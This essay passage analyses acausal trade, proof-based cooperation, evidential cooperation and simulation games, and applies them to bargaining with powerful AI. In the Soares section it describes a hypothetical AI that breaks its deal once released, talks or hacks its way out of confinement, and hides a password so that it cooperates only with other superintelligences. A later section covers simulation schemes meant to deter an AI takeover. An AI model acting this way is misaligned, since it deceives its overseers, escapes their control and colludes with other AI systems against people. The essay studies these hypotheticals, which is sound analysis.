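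This reasoning doesn't favour the good outcome, though. If each program instead searched for a proof that the other takes, and took if it found one, both would take by the same argument. Filan compares this to a self-fulfilling prophecy, where you have to be careful to set up the right one. If two islanders each stay at home because they are convinced that the other is staying at home, their choices depend on each other just as much as those of two islanders who cooperate.

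Payor's lemma, named after James Payor, gives a shorter proof of cooperation. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem*, a 2023 LessWrong post, uses it to show how a whole group can cooperate. The proof takes about six lines, compared with about eighteen if you have to prove Löb's theorem first.

Let *x* mean "everyone in the group cooperates", and let □ mean "the group can prove that". *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* suggests reading □*x* → *x* as a kind of trustworthiness: if the group proves that it will cooperate, then it really will. The lemma says that if you can prove □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, you can prove *x*. In other words, if a group is certain to cooperate once it has proved itself trustworthy, it will cooperate. You can prove each of these lines in turn:

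1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*). If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy, because it cooperates whatever it has or hasn't proved.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*). So if the group can prove that it cooperates, it can prove that it is trustworthy.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. This is the assumption: proof of trustworthiness is enough to make the group cooperate.
4. □*x* → *x*. Lines 2 and 3 together show that the group is trustworthy.
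5. □(□*x* → *x*). You have just proved line 4, so the group can prove it too.
6. *x*. By lines 3 and 5, the group cooperates.

Each member only has to check that the group as a whole is trustworthy, without working out what one member thinks a second member thinks about a third.

In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch uses these results to argue that reasoning takes less computation than simulation, because nested arguments can finish in a few lines while nested simulations may never finish. He is probably right, since a simulating program has to run longer the less often it gives blindly, while the length of the proof by Löb's theorem doesn't depend on how much risk you accept.

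The two sides can use different methods. Suppose Oesterheld's simulating program meets the simple proof-based program, which looks for a proof that if it gives, the other program will too. The simulating program either gives unconditionally or copies its opponent's choice, so it will give if its opponent does. The proof-based program can prove this, so it gives, and the simulating program does too.

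A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* strongly doubts that proofs are the right model of acausal trade, because searching for proofs is intractable and nobody knows how to extend the results naturally much beyond FairBots playing the prisoner's dilemma. Oesterheld likes the proof-based work but has a similar doubt about which programs you could prove things about in practice. Filan answered that the proofs stand for good beliefs that two agents might have about each other. He hoped that something like Löb's theorem holds for those beliefs too, but didn't know whether it does. According to the wiki entry *Payor's Lemma*, the lemma might have a version for probabilities where Löb's theorem breaks down, but that is still a hope. For now, the objection is a good one, though the reviewer still expects there to be some other mathematical justification for cooperation between similar reasoners.

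A more basic problem for the islanders is that they can't read each other's code, as the programs can. Oesterheld notes that governments and other institutions come fairly close to this, because they publish laws and constitutions that constrain them. You have nothing similar for the other islander, so although you can prove that FairBot cooperates with FairBot, you can't prove that the other islander decides anything like FairBot. Proof can make a conditional counterparty extremely accurate, so that 2*a* − 1 is close to 1, but you can't use it to find *s*. If only one in twenty possible islanders decides this way, *D* is at most about 0.05.

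### Cooperating because you are alike

The other islander's choice may depend on yours even if neither of you models the other in detail. If the two of you are similar enough, your decision is evidence about theirs. Hofstadter called this idea superrationality, and *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) combines it with the view that the universe is vast. Such a universe probably contains agents who think about these problems much as you do but want different things. If you take their values into account, they are more likely to take yours into account. This is called evidential cooperation in large worlds.

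It also gives a different answer to the free-rider question. If you decide to save yourself the effort and let the other agents cooperate, those who reason like you will probably decide the same.

Oesterheld explains in *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide* that you may have reason to help someone who can't do anything for you, because it makes it more likely that others in a similar position will help you. In a ring of islands where each person can help only the next island to the east, you can't repay your western neighbour. But if you help your eastern neighbour, that is evidence that people in this ring help to the east, and so that your western neighbour will help you, even without checking what you did.

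Oesterheld thinks that in practice we should promote cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and make sure that our descendants, who will know better how to benefit distant agents, take part. Campaigning for your own values looks less worthwhile than it otherwise would, because if you do it, other agents are probably campaigning for theirs, and the efforts may cancel out.

Treutlein's model in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* makes it possible to calculate who gains. It divides agents into types according to their values and circumstances, and assumes that you can add up what each agent does for you. If there are *n* agents, the expected utility of an agent of type *t* is

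(what it does for itself) + (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*t*′ | *t*) × *u*(*t*′, *t*)

The sum is over all types *t*′, including *t* itself. The term *p*(*t*′ | *t*) is the probability that an agent of type *t* assigns to any other agent being of type *t*′, and *u*(*t*′, *t*) is how much an agent of type *t*′ does for the values of type *t*. When *n* is large, the sum dominates, and what you do for yourself hardly matters.

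Cooperating has a downside that is easy to overlook, because the sum includes your own type. Suppose you are a tortoise lover and every island has both fruit trees and tortoises. If you decide to spend an afternoon on the trees, other tortoise lovers who think like you will do the same, and their tortoises will get less attention. Say you lose 1 for each tortoise lover who spends the afternoon on trees, and gain 2 for each tree lover who spends it on tortoises. If 40% of the others are tree lovers, the average gain is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and the average loss is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so you gain overall. If only 30% are tree lovers, the gain is 0.6 and the loss is 0.7, and you would be better off if everyone looked after their own favourites.

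Even when both types gain, the gain may be small. Suppose the benefits of work grow with the square root of the time spent, so that four afternoons do only twice as much good as one. If each type thinks half of the others are of the opposite type, the best even-handed deal is for everyone to divide their time equally between the two causes, and both types end up 41% better off. If each thinks only a quarter are, the best such deal is for everyone to give the other cause a tenth of their time, and the gain is only about 5%. Treutlein finds that with square-root returns, the gain falls roughly with the square of the share each type believes to be of the opposite type, which is Armstrong's double decrease again. The gain falls more slowly if returns are logarithmic.

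All these calculations assume that the agents' decisions depend on each other. Treutlein uses Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, which is a joint belief about everyone's actions in which each agent's action looks best to them when they treat it as evidence about what the others do. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be a dependency equilibrium. But if the agents' actions are independent, only the ordinary equilibria remain, and in this model everyone in those equilibria just pursues their own values. You can use the model to calculate how much you would gain from dependence, but not to estimate how much dependence there is.

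Dependency equilibria also allow too many possible deals. Treutlein proves that any outcome that makes everyone better off than an ordinary equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Agents who are willing to cooperate but choose different deals will gain less. Treutlein suggests that agents might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximizes the product of everyone's gains. But this solution can be unstable, because some agents may do better by leaving and making a deal among themselves.

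### Adding up weak correlations

Although your similarity to any one distant agent may be slight, there could be a great many of them. Suppose a million agents could each do something worth 0.01 to you, and each is 0.001 more likely to do it if you do your part. Your part costs 1. The expected benefit is

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10

so you should do it, if thinking about it costs you less than 9. A *D* of 0.001 corresponds to a predictor who is right just 50.05% of the time. No single agent would be worth bothering with, since each contributes only 0.00001.

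If *D* is 0.0001, the total is 1, which only covers your costs. If it is 0.00001, the total is 0.1, which is less than your costs, so it is better to ignore all million of them. It is very hard to see how you could tell these values apart for agents you have never observed. An error of 0.001 made no difference when *D* was 0.2, but here it could account for the whole effect. You could assume there are more agents to offset a lower correlation, but your conclusion would then depend on guesses about both the size of the universe and the agents' similarity to you.

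The total also leaves out the choices of agents who share your values. Suppose another million of them are each 0.001 more likely to do their part if you do yours, and each takes 0.005 away from something you care about by doing so. That raises your expected loss from 1 to 6, which is still less than your gain of 10. If each took away 0.01 instead, your loss would be 11 and the deal would no longer be worthwhile.

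It also matters what the 0.001 represents. Your choice might be weak evidence about each agent separately, in which case you can expect about a thousand extra agents to do their part. Or there might be a one-in-a-thousand chance that all million agents decide exactly as you do, and otherwise no connection. The expected benefit is 10 either way, but the second case is much closer to Pascal's mugging, because you are relying on a small chance of a large reward and will almost certainly get nothing.

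Oesterheld told Filan that it is hard to say how similar people are even to their own brothers. Similarity is much easier to judge between computer programs, where exact copies are common. A distant civilisation that evolved separately is presumably less like you than your brother is.

Theory gives some reason to think that the correlation isn't zero. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study idealised agents that predict their own actions along with everything else in the world. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. They might be similar because they have a common origin, like two AI systems built from the same base model, or because they independently reached the same solution to a problem. The agent will cooperate with a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues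 also prove that if an agent starts out assuming that simpler universes are more likely, it will always expect its own behaviour to carry some information about its surroundings, because a universe of similar agents takes less information to describe.

The proof makes it harder to claim that *D* is exactly zero, but it doesn't show whether *D* is 0.1 or a billionth. "Some information" could also mean that distant agents tend to do the opposite of what you choose.

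You can probably increase the correlation by making the decision more general. Very few agents will ever ask whether to prune fruit trees for a stranger who guards tortoise eggs. Many more might ask whether to do something for distant agents who reason as they do, and your answer to that question is evidence about theirs. But a general decision leaves each agent to work out what would help, and some will get it wrong. You should also count only the agents who consider the question, because your answer isn't correlated with the behavior of those who never do.

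Interest in the idea has been modest. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, lists work on evidential cooperation from 2017 to 2025 in its *Overview*, but says it doesn't currently treat the topic as a research priority.

### Why a causal reasoner still declines

A causal decision theorist can accept all these correlations and still refuse to cooperate, because your decision doesn't cause the others. On this view, *D* is zero for each of the million agents, so the total is zero.

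The same theorist can submit FairBot in the program game because the other program reads the submitted code, so the choice of program causally affects what the other program does. The program games show that cooperation is possible between programs that can inspect each other. That is limited evidence about the islanders, because it doesn't show that it is rational to cooperate with someone who can't inspect you.

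The evidential reasoner replies that you should expect 10 more if you cooperate than if you don't, and that this difference is what should matter to you. If you can't decide which theory is right, you could multiply the benefit by your confidence in the evidential view. With 20% confidence, the benefit of 10 becomes 2, which is still more than the 1 you give up by cooperating. With 5% confidence, it becomes 0.5, so you should decline.

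This compromise assumes that you can compare benefits under the two theories on a single scale, which a causal theorist has reason to resist. With a hundred million agents instead of one million, the total would be 1,000, and someone 99% sure of the causal view would still have to cooperate. If the universe is large enough, almost any doubt about causal decision theory would override it.

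## When one side can compute far more than the other

So far, you and the other islander have been about equally good at predicting each other. Now suppose one of you has a computer that can predict every chore the other will do, while the other has only a pencil. Sometimes this leaves both of you, even the computer's owner, worse off than if nobody had a computer.

This is because a deal needs the dependence to go in both directions. An islander's *D* can be high only if the other islander can predict them. If the other islander's *D* is low, yours can fall to zero however good their computer is.

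| Who can predict | What happens to your *D* | Whether to engage |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | It can be close to 1, if each side does its part only when it predicts that the other will | Yes, if *q* × *b* is well above your costs |
| Only the counterparty | It is high if the counterparty has its own reasons to reward you, and about zero if it just wants what it can get | Only if you know why it would keep its side |
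| Only you | It depends on how much the counterparty knows about the way you decide, and you set it to zero if you treat the prediction as settled | Yes, if the counterparty would predict something else of a different sort of person |
| Neither side | It is small, because it rests on similarity alone | Only if your part is very cheap or a great many counterparties resemble you |

### Both sides can predict

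One commenter in the online debate about acausal trade has described a case where refusing to consider such trade would seem foolish. Several factions on Earth disagree about what to do with the rest of the universe. They can't compromise and don't want a war, so they divide space between them, and each sends out probes run by agents that serve its values. When the probes arrive, the agents turn much of the matter and energy of stars into computers, at first just to work out how best to pursue their goals. They end up with far more computing power than anyone had in the Solar System, and use some of it to simulate each other.

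Space is expanding, so by this time some of the probes can no longer signal each other. They may still know something about each other's regions from light that arrived earlier. Suppose a probe sent by tortoise lovers has ended up among planets that suit fruit trees, and one sent by tree lovers has ended up among planets that suit tortoises. Each can do 1 unit of good for its own faction or 3 units for the other. They can't change places, but each can work for the other's faction. Each does so only if its simulations show that the other is likely enough to do the same.

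A probe gives up 1 to gain 3, so it needs a *D* above a third, and good simulations could bring *D* close to 1. The shared origin also makes *q* high, because each probe knows that the others exist, who sent them and what they want. The commenter admits that the example is set up to favor trade, and thinks that limits on simulation may well rule out trade between universes. The example shows that acausal trade can make sense, but most possible counterparties share no ancestor with you who could tell you what they were built for. Even a probe has to consider that another may have rewritten itself since launch.

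*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies a more exact version of mutual prediction. Two AI agents face a prisoner's dilemma, and a device simulates their encounter and shows the simulation to both of them before they act. If the simulated agents have no such device, the real agents still defect, because they know from having watched a simulation that they are real and that nobody will watch them in turn.

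The simulated agents therefore watch a simulation too, and so on down the chain. As in Oesterheld's simulating program, a small chance of stopping at each level, say 1%, keeps the chain from running forever. An agent now can't tell whether it is real. However many simulations it has watched, it is 99% likely to be in one itself.

Suppose two agents play the game from Oesterheld's work on programs, in which each either takes $1 or gives the other $3. Both follow the rule that they give unless a simulation has shown someone taking. An agent that breaks the rule has a 1% chance of being real, in which case it gains $1. Otherwise it is simulated, and the agents above it see it take and do the same, so the real agents get $1 each instead of $3. Breaking the rule therefore means a 99% chance of losing $2 and a 1% chance of gaining $1, so both agents give.

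Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to a repeated game in which the deepest simulation is the first round. Repeated games can support cooperation, but they can also support many other outcomes, so the deals that mutual prediction makes possible may be unfair. For example, one agent could use the same kind of rule to insist that it takes while the other gives whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten.

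The device also holds both agents' source code and shows them the same simulation, which isolated agents can't arrange for themselves. Two distant probes would each have to run their own simulation, based on a guess about the other's code, and their chains of simulations could stop at different depths.

### Only the counterparty can predict

Nate Soares, who helped develop functional decision theory, thinks some people misunderstand it when they hope that a powerful AI would leave humanity a few stars because agents that use the theory cooperate with each other. Such an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem only because what the predictor does depends on what the agent will do. If somebody fills the opaque box without regard to what the agent will do, the agent takes both boxes.

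Soares imagines that some humans have an AI that wants only paperclips. It is confined to a computer, and they can choose whether to release it. He expects that in reality the AI would talk or hack its way out, or someone would release it because a competitor was close behind, but he sets this aside. The humans offer to release the AI in exchange for half the universe. They examine its code and don't fully understand it, but it looks like the kind of mind that keeps bargains, so they estimate a 50% chance that it will keep this one. Releasing it gives them a quarter of the universe in expectation, which is much more than they expect from the next AI somebody builds, so they let it out.

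The AI can work out that the humans were guessing. They would have reached the same 50% if the AI had been planning to keep everything, because they couldn't tell a faithful AI from a traitor. Either one gets out, but a faithful AI gets half the universe and a traitor gets all of it. Being faithful earns the AI nothing, so it turns the whole universe into paperclips.

The humans wouldn't need a perfect test to change this. Suppose they release a faithful AI with probability *f* and a traitor with probability *t*. If the AI gets nothing when it stays shut in, it can expect ½*f* of the universe from being faithful and *t* from being a traitor, so being faithful pays when

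*f* > 2*t*

If the humans' guess ignores the difference, *f* and *t* are equal and the condition fails. If the humans can tell the two apart 60% of the time, *f* is 0.6 and *t* is 0.4, so the faithful AI expects 0.3 and the traitor 0.4. At 70% accuracy, the faithful AI expects 0.35 and the traitor 0.3. Being faithful becomes the better choice for the AI when accuracy passes two-thirds.

But the humans have to judge the particular AI accurately. Humans who look at many designs may well approve the trustworthy ones more often, but Soares points out that an AI's decision whether to keep its word depends on whether these humans would have noticed if it, with the code it has, was going to betray them.

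It also has a stronger incentive to look faithful than to be faithful. Soares gives the example of an AI that hides a password in an obscure part of its mind and cooperates only with partners who understand it well enough to read the password. An alien superintelligence finds the password, so the AI cooperates with it. The humans see a mind that they mostly understand, but they miss the password and get nothing from the AI.

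The humans could ask for a single star system, which is about one part in 10²⁴ of the reachable universe. The AI would then give up almost nothing, and *f* would need to exceed *t* by only about that proportion. Soares replies that a superintelligence could become confident enough that the humans were not looking in the right place. A probability of 10⁻²⁴ is about the chance of 80 coin tosses all landing heads, and the AI could gather this much evidence by studying how humans think and watching them make the mistake. He calls this a guess, and it is a weaker argument than the one about half the universe. He allows that a last star system may be worth very little to an AI whose goals don't keep growing with its resources, but he still thinks the humans would get nothing.

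He adds that anyone able to check all this wouldn't need the bargain. If you can confirm that an AI will keep its promise, and that it means the same thing by the promise as you do, you know enough to build an AI that does what you want unconditionally. This is a good reply to someone who hopes to trade with an AI they are building, but it doesn't apply to distant counterparties, because you can't rebuild the other islander.

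The main argument still applies. An islander with a computer predicts you almost perfectly, but *s*, the share of counterparties whose help is conditional on yours, may still be close to zero, and so may *D*. You have only a pencil and a general idea of what islanders are like. If you prune on that basis, you will prune whether the other islander guards the eggs or stays in bed. A self-interested islander with a computer will predict this and stay in bed.

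### Why Newcomb's predictor needs no checking

You can't inspect the predictor in Newcomb's problem either, yet you will probably get the million if you leave the thousand. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, observe that the predictor in this literature generally isn't strategic. The problem stipulates how she responds to her prediction. She has nothing to gain from you by leaving the box empty, so you don't need to work out whether she would betray you.

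Soares's argument therefore applies to counterparties that keep their side only when doing so benefits them. Before you deal with a more powerful agent, you need a reason to think it would reward you even if you can't catch it cheating. Perhaps its makers built it to keep bargains. Or perhaps it likes to reward people who help strangers, in which case *s* is high whether or not you can check.

The islander might also behave well towards you because of how others would treat it if it didn't. Oesterheld gave a similar reason for being nice to a program that always gives, and Soares applies it to a rock with "cooperate" written on it. Suppose 10% of an agent's opponents are such rocks, and the other 90% cooperate with the agent only if it would cooperate with both them and a rock. The agent should then cooperate with the rocks too. You are in the rock's position because you can't respond to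 what the islander actually does.

Soares doubts that enough agents are like that 90%, and doubts even more that they would offer an AI enough to make up for half a universe. Guarding tortoise eggs takes only one afternoon a week, so others would have to offer far less to make it worthwhile. His argument is strongest when the counterparty has a lot to gain from cheating, which is also when you would most want the deal to be real.

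### Paying to check

If the trouble is that you can't tell a faithful counterparty from a traitor, it would help to be able to pay for a test. Kovařík and colleagues work out what happens when one player can simulate the other at a price. Alice has $100,000 in the bank and is thinking of letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split equally. If it defects, it pretends to malfunction and Bobble keeps the whole $150,000. Alice can also walk out. In thousands of dollars, the payoffs are:

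| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | Alice 25, Bobble 25 | Alice −100, Bobble 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Bobble would defect on anyone who trusted it, so Alice walks out and nobody makes any money. Every Nash equilibrium of this game has this outcome, where a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing only their own.

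Bobble then shares some of the AI's source code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox and find out what it will do. If she always paid for this and trusted the AI only if it passed, Bobble would always cooperate, and she would be wasting her money. But if she stopped paying, Bobble would start to defect. In the new equilibrium, both sides randomize, so Alice sometimes pays for the test and Bobble sometimes defects.

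Let *d* be the chance that Bobble defects, and count payoffs in thousands of dollars. If Alice trusts blindly, she expects 25 × (1 − *d*) − 100*d*, which is 25 − 125*d*. If she simulates, she collects 25 only when Bobble cooperates and pays 7 every time, so she expects 18 − 25*d*. She is indifferent between the two when *d* is 7%. Bobble gets 25 for sure by cooperating, and 150 by defecting if Alice trusts blindly. It is indifferent when she trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the rest of the time. On average Alice makes $16,250 and Bobble makes $25,000, where before they had nothing.

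If the programmer charged only $1,000, Alice would still check five times in six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent and Bobble's payoffs haven't changed. But Bobble would defect only 1% of the time. If the price rose above $20,000, the arrangement would collapse, because Alice would expect to lose money whether she trusted or checked.

The old equilibrium also remains. If Alice is convinced that Bobble will defect, she walks out without running a simulation, and Bobble has no reason to be honest. So simulation makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this result holds for trust games in which both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the second player could openly commit to an action. Except in games with certain ties in the payoffs, simulation always adds an equilibrium that is better for both players than any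 they had before, provided that running it reduces the first player's payoff by a small enough amount.

An acausal negotiator has to count the resources used for simulation as part of *k*, but simulating the counterparty often enough gives it a reason to do its part. Alice, however, isn't causally isolated from Bobble. The company sends her its code, she sees the simulation's result before she decides, and Bobble can gain only if she hands over her savings. The model also assumes that the simulation is perfectly accurate, that the AI can't tell it from reality, and that the AI Alice tests is the one she will deal with. The other islander can't send you their source code. You would have to guess it before you could simulate them, and even a perfect simulation would be useless if you guessed wrong.

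### When checking does harm

Alice and Bobble lack only trust. In other games, simulation can hurt one or both players. It can only help the simulator and hurt the player being simulated when one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in a game of guessing a number.

It can also hurt the simulator. Suppose that Alice chooses up or down and Bob chooses left or right. The payoffs, with Alice's first, are:

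| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Bob does better by choosing left whatever Alice does, so she chooses down and gets 2 while he gets 1. If Alice can simulate Bob, he can choose right instead, knowing that she will foresee this and that her best response is up. He then gets 2 and she gets 1. Her ability to predict him gives him the advantage of committing first. Both outcomes are possible when simulation is free, but only the second is possible if someone pays Alice to simulate.

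In another example, one player's greater computing power leaves both worse off. Two people could start a business that would earn them 100 each. The second would keep their share in an account with a four-letter password. The first could try to guess the password and steal the money, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means prison, so the business goes ahead. If the first player has enough computing power to simulate the second, they can find out the password. The second player expects this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

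Kovařík and colleagues show that determining whether the ability to simulate will help is computationally hard for games of arbitrary form, so no simple test works in general. They also give a game where both players do best if simulation takes some resources, but not too many. The password example shows that a counterparty should not always want you to understand it better, because some of what you learn could help you rob it.

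### Counterparties that toss coins

Alice's programmer learns exactly what the AI will do, even if it decides randomly. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Here Bob builds a robot to act for him, and Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate it, but she learns only how likely it is to cooperate. She can lend Bob $100,000. If the robot cooperates, they each make $20,000, and if it defects, Bob keeps the money.

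If Alice would trust a robot that always cooperates, she would also trust one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Bob would make more by building that one. He can keep lowering the rate. At 85%, Alice makes just enough on average to cover the $2,000 cost of simulating the robot. Bob can go lower still, because Alice has already spent that money when she decides whether to trust the robot, so she should trust any robot that cooperates more than 83.3% of the time.

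So Bob builds one that cooperates 83.5% of the time. Trusting it is worth an average of $200 to Alice, which is less than the simulation costs, so she has no reason to simulate. Without the threat of a simulation, Bob has no reason to be even 83.5% honest. They are back where they started, and Alice walks out.

Alice does better if she can trust Bob partially. Suppose she has a safer way to invest, where honesty earns each of them $10,000 and a theft costs her only $25,000. She prefers this option when the robot's cooperation rate is below about 88%. Bob earns much less from partial trust, so he keeps the rate at 88.3%, where she still trusts him fully. That leaves her enough profit to make a cheap simulation worthwhile. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob mostly uses the robot that cooperates 88.3% of the time and occasionally one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes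 trusts him partially without simulating, and both make money.

Hidden randomness can also help, since in some games a player will cooperate only if they have some privacy. A player who picks a password at random has less to fear from a simulator who can't predict it.

In this model, Bob still shares the robot's specification with Alice, which no isolated counterparty can do. But the way Bob reduces his side of the bargain is a problem for acausal trade too. Suppose you are certain that the other islander exists, and thinking about them takes no effort. With a benefit of 100 and a cost of 1, you will prune for any *D* above 0.01. An islander who can predict this could guard the eggs in just over 1% of the weeks when you prune and in none of the others. You would keep pruning and be hardly better off than if you had never thought of them. To get more, you have to respond to how much they offer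 as well as whether they offer anything. Soares makes the same point about the AI and the universe, arguing that humans who can't tell what share they are being offered won't get a fair one.

### Only you can predict

Now you have the computer, and the other islander has the pencil. Alice's game with Bob showed that predicting the other player can hurt you. The same thing can happen in a version of Newcomb's problem usually called "agent simulates predictor". Gary Drescher described it, and a forum user called cousin_it presented it in 2011 in *Example decision theory problem*.

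You are an updateless agent with enough computing power to simulate the predictor in full. She can't simulate you. She knows how you make decisions in general, and how much computing power you have, and she works out the rest by reasoning. Then:

1. You simulate her and find out what she predicted.
2. You now treat her prediction as a certainty, which nothing you choose can alter.
3. Whatever she predicted, you get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so you take both.
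4. She knows that you simulate her and then reason like this. She predicts that you will take both, and leaves the opaque box empty.

You end up with $1,000. Someone with a cheaper computer, who couldn't work out her prediction and left the thousand, would have got $1,000,000.

This happens because the agent is updateless only about what it observes. When it calculates something, it believes the answer without asking which policy would have looked best before the calculation. By treating the prediction as settled, it sets *D* to zero, as a causal reasoner would. The result is surprising because updateless agents do well when both boxes are transparent, and calculating what is in a box seems a lot like looking into it.

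A predictor whose answer you can calculate still reached it by thinking about how you decide, and would have reached a different one for an agent who decides differently. Being able to calculate her answer is therefore not a reason to treat her like a rock and take both boxes. Treating her that way would be right if she would have predicted the same thing of anybody.

### Trusting the prediction

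A faster computer alone doesn't cause the trouble. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post by orthonormal, compares two versions of Newcomb's problem in which both sides look for mathematical proofs. The predictor tries to prove what the agent will do, and fills the opaque box if she proves that the agent will take only that box. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

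One side uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger and can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves about whole numbers is true.

In the first version, the agent has the stronger axioms. It can prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound, and therefore that she will predict one box if and only if the agent takes one box. The agent finds no proof that any action leads to $1,001,000, but it finds a proof that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, so it takes one box and gets the million.

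In the second version, the predictor has the stronger axioms. The agent can still follow her calculation to its result, but it can't prove that her reasoning is sound. If she has predicted one box, the agent proves that taking both leads to $1,001,000, and takes both. If she has predicted two, the agent proves that taking both leads to $1,000, finds no proof of anything better, and still takes both. The predictor can prove all this in advance, so she leaves the opaque box empty.

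The second agent loses because it can calculate the prediction but has no grounds to trust it. One commenter on the post suggested that taking both boxes might be right in that case, since the agent can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The commenter still worried that the agent proves that taking one box would get it nothing, and doesn't prove that it would get a million.

In principle, the agent could avoid the problem by working out that acting on a long calculation of this kind leads to only $1,000, and then ignoring the answer even though it knows it. People sometimes decide not to let what they find out affect what they do, but when the problem was first discussed, the formal versions of updateless decision theory had no way to represent this step. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists later posts on the problem, including one on whether it is "fair".

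Suppose you could use your computer to find out whether the other islander will guard the eggs this week. If you plan to skip the pruning whenever the answer is yes, someone who knows roughly what you are like will expect that and won't guard them, so your plan eliminates *D*. It is better to use the computer to work out how their guess about your pruning would change if you were a different sort of person, because this tells you how large *D* is. If they would expect pruning from anybody, you can leave the trees alone, but if they judge you by your character, you may have a reason to prune.

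### Neither side can predict

If neither of you has a computer, you again have to guess what islanders are like. According to an argument on LessWrong, this might be enough. You may only need to know that the counterparty is a powerful optimiser (an agent very good at getting what it wants), roughly what it wants, and that it can use resources to get it. If you could do best by defecting, then by symmetry so could the counterparty, and you would both end up worse off. So two good optimisers should cooperate.

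This argument depends entirely on the symmetry assumption that the counterparty will make the same decision as you, which means assuming that *D* is close to 1. An agent can be powerful without reasoning as you do about agents it can't check on. It may use a different decision theory, or it may never have considered the question.

A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* argues that an updateless policy is a good way to use coordination that already exists, such as between you today and you tomorrow, but doesn't help establish it between agents who never thought about each other. The probes can coordinate because the same planet sent them out and they can simulate each other. Two islanders with pencils can rely only on whatever similarity they happen to share.

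If that similarity gives you a *D* of 0.01, *q* is 0.1 and the benefit is 100, the other islander's help is worth 0.1 to you in expectation. That doesn't justify spending an afternoon on the trees, though it might justify not leaning your ladder against them.

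## When the other side may be simulating you

The other islander's computer could run a copy of you so detailed that the copy has your memories, sees your fruit trees and wonders whether to prune them. If you can't rule out being that copy, your choice may have ordinary causal effects on the other islander, so even a causal decision theorist has a reason to prune.

Suppose the other islander guards the eggs if the copy prunes, and otherwise stays in bed. You think there is a 2% chance that you are the copy. If you are, pruning makes real eggs safe, which is worth 100 to you because you care about tortoises wherever they live. If you are the original, pruning has no effect on the other island. A causal reasoner therefore expects 0.02 × 100 = 2 from pruning, which is more than the effort of 1. The chance of being the copy replaces *q* × *D* in the inequality.

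This works only because the copy cares about something outside the computer. A copy that cared only about its own comfort would gain nothing from safe eggs, so the other islander would have to reward the copy itself, perhaps by keeping it running.

### From a promise to a payment

The philosopher Adam Elga described a case of this kind in 2004. Dr. Evil, who is about to destroy the Earth, learns that his enemies have made an exact duplicate of him in a replica of his base and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender because he may be the duplicate, but he wasn't entirely comfortable with that conclusion.

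Rolf Nelson's 2007 proposal applied the idea to AI. In Nelson's scenario, people in 2040 either build a friendly AI or accidentally release a rogue one whose only goal is to calculate some number to 400 decimal places. The rogue AI would turn the Earth into a computer to do this, killing everyone. In 2007, you publicly promise that if the friendly AI comes first, you will ask it in 2050 to make a copy of the rogue AI, with the goals, beliefs and inputs that the original would have had. If the copy tries to destroy humanity, you will switch it off before it finishes its calculation. If it rewrites itself to be friendly and calculates the number harmlessly, you will let it finish. A rogue AI that has read the internet knows about your promise, but can't tell whether it is the original or the copy.

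Suppose the rogue AI has a 90% chance of finishing if it leaves humanity alone. If it takes the Earth, it has a 99% chance of finishing if it is the original and no chance if it is the copy. Taking the Earth is therefore better only if its chance of being the original is above 0.90/0.99, or about 91%, so a 10% chance of being the copy is enough to stop it.

Nelson also suggested settling the details later, by asking the friendly AI which promise would have worked best and then keeping that one. According to the blog that carries *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), keeping such a promise should take no more than about 0.00001 of humanity's later resources, and making it should improve humanity's prospects by at least that proportion, for example by lowering the chance of destruction from 50% to below 49.9995%. The idea reappears in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as "anthropic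 capture". *Message to Any Future AI* argues directly to the AI that it is probably in a simulation that tests its benevolence, and that nobody can say how many levels the simulation has.

Nelson's rogue AI has a goal that is unusually easy to satisfy in a simulation, because a calculation done there is still a real calculation. Simulated paperclips would not satisfy an AI that wants real ones. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) avoids this problem by proposing to reward the AI in the real universe.

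The scheme assumes that humanity sometimes builds a superintelligence that shares its values and then settles a large part of the universe. Humanity then spends a small share of its resources simulating societies that are about to build their own superintelligence. In some of these simulations, an AI with other goals takes over. To pass the simulators' test, this AI has to prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, avoid harming people, and rewrite itself so that it will leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it ten real planets, whereas an AI that fails can expect at most a server to run on.

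The AI has to rewrite itself before it becomes smart enough to tell whether it is in a simulation. A real AI that complies will grow more confident that it is real as it spreads through space, because nobody would bother to simulate so much of it. But by then it will already have made itself unwilling to harm people.

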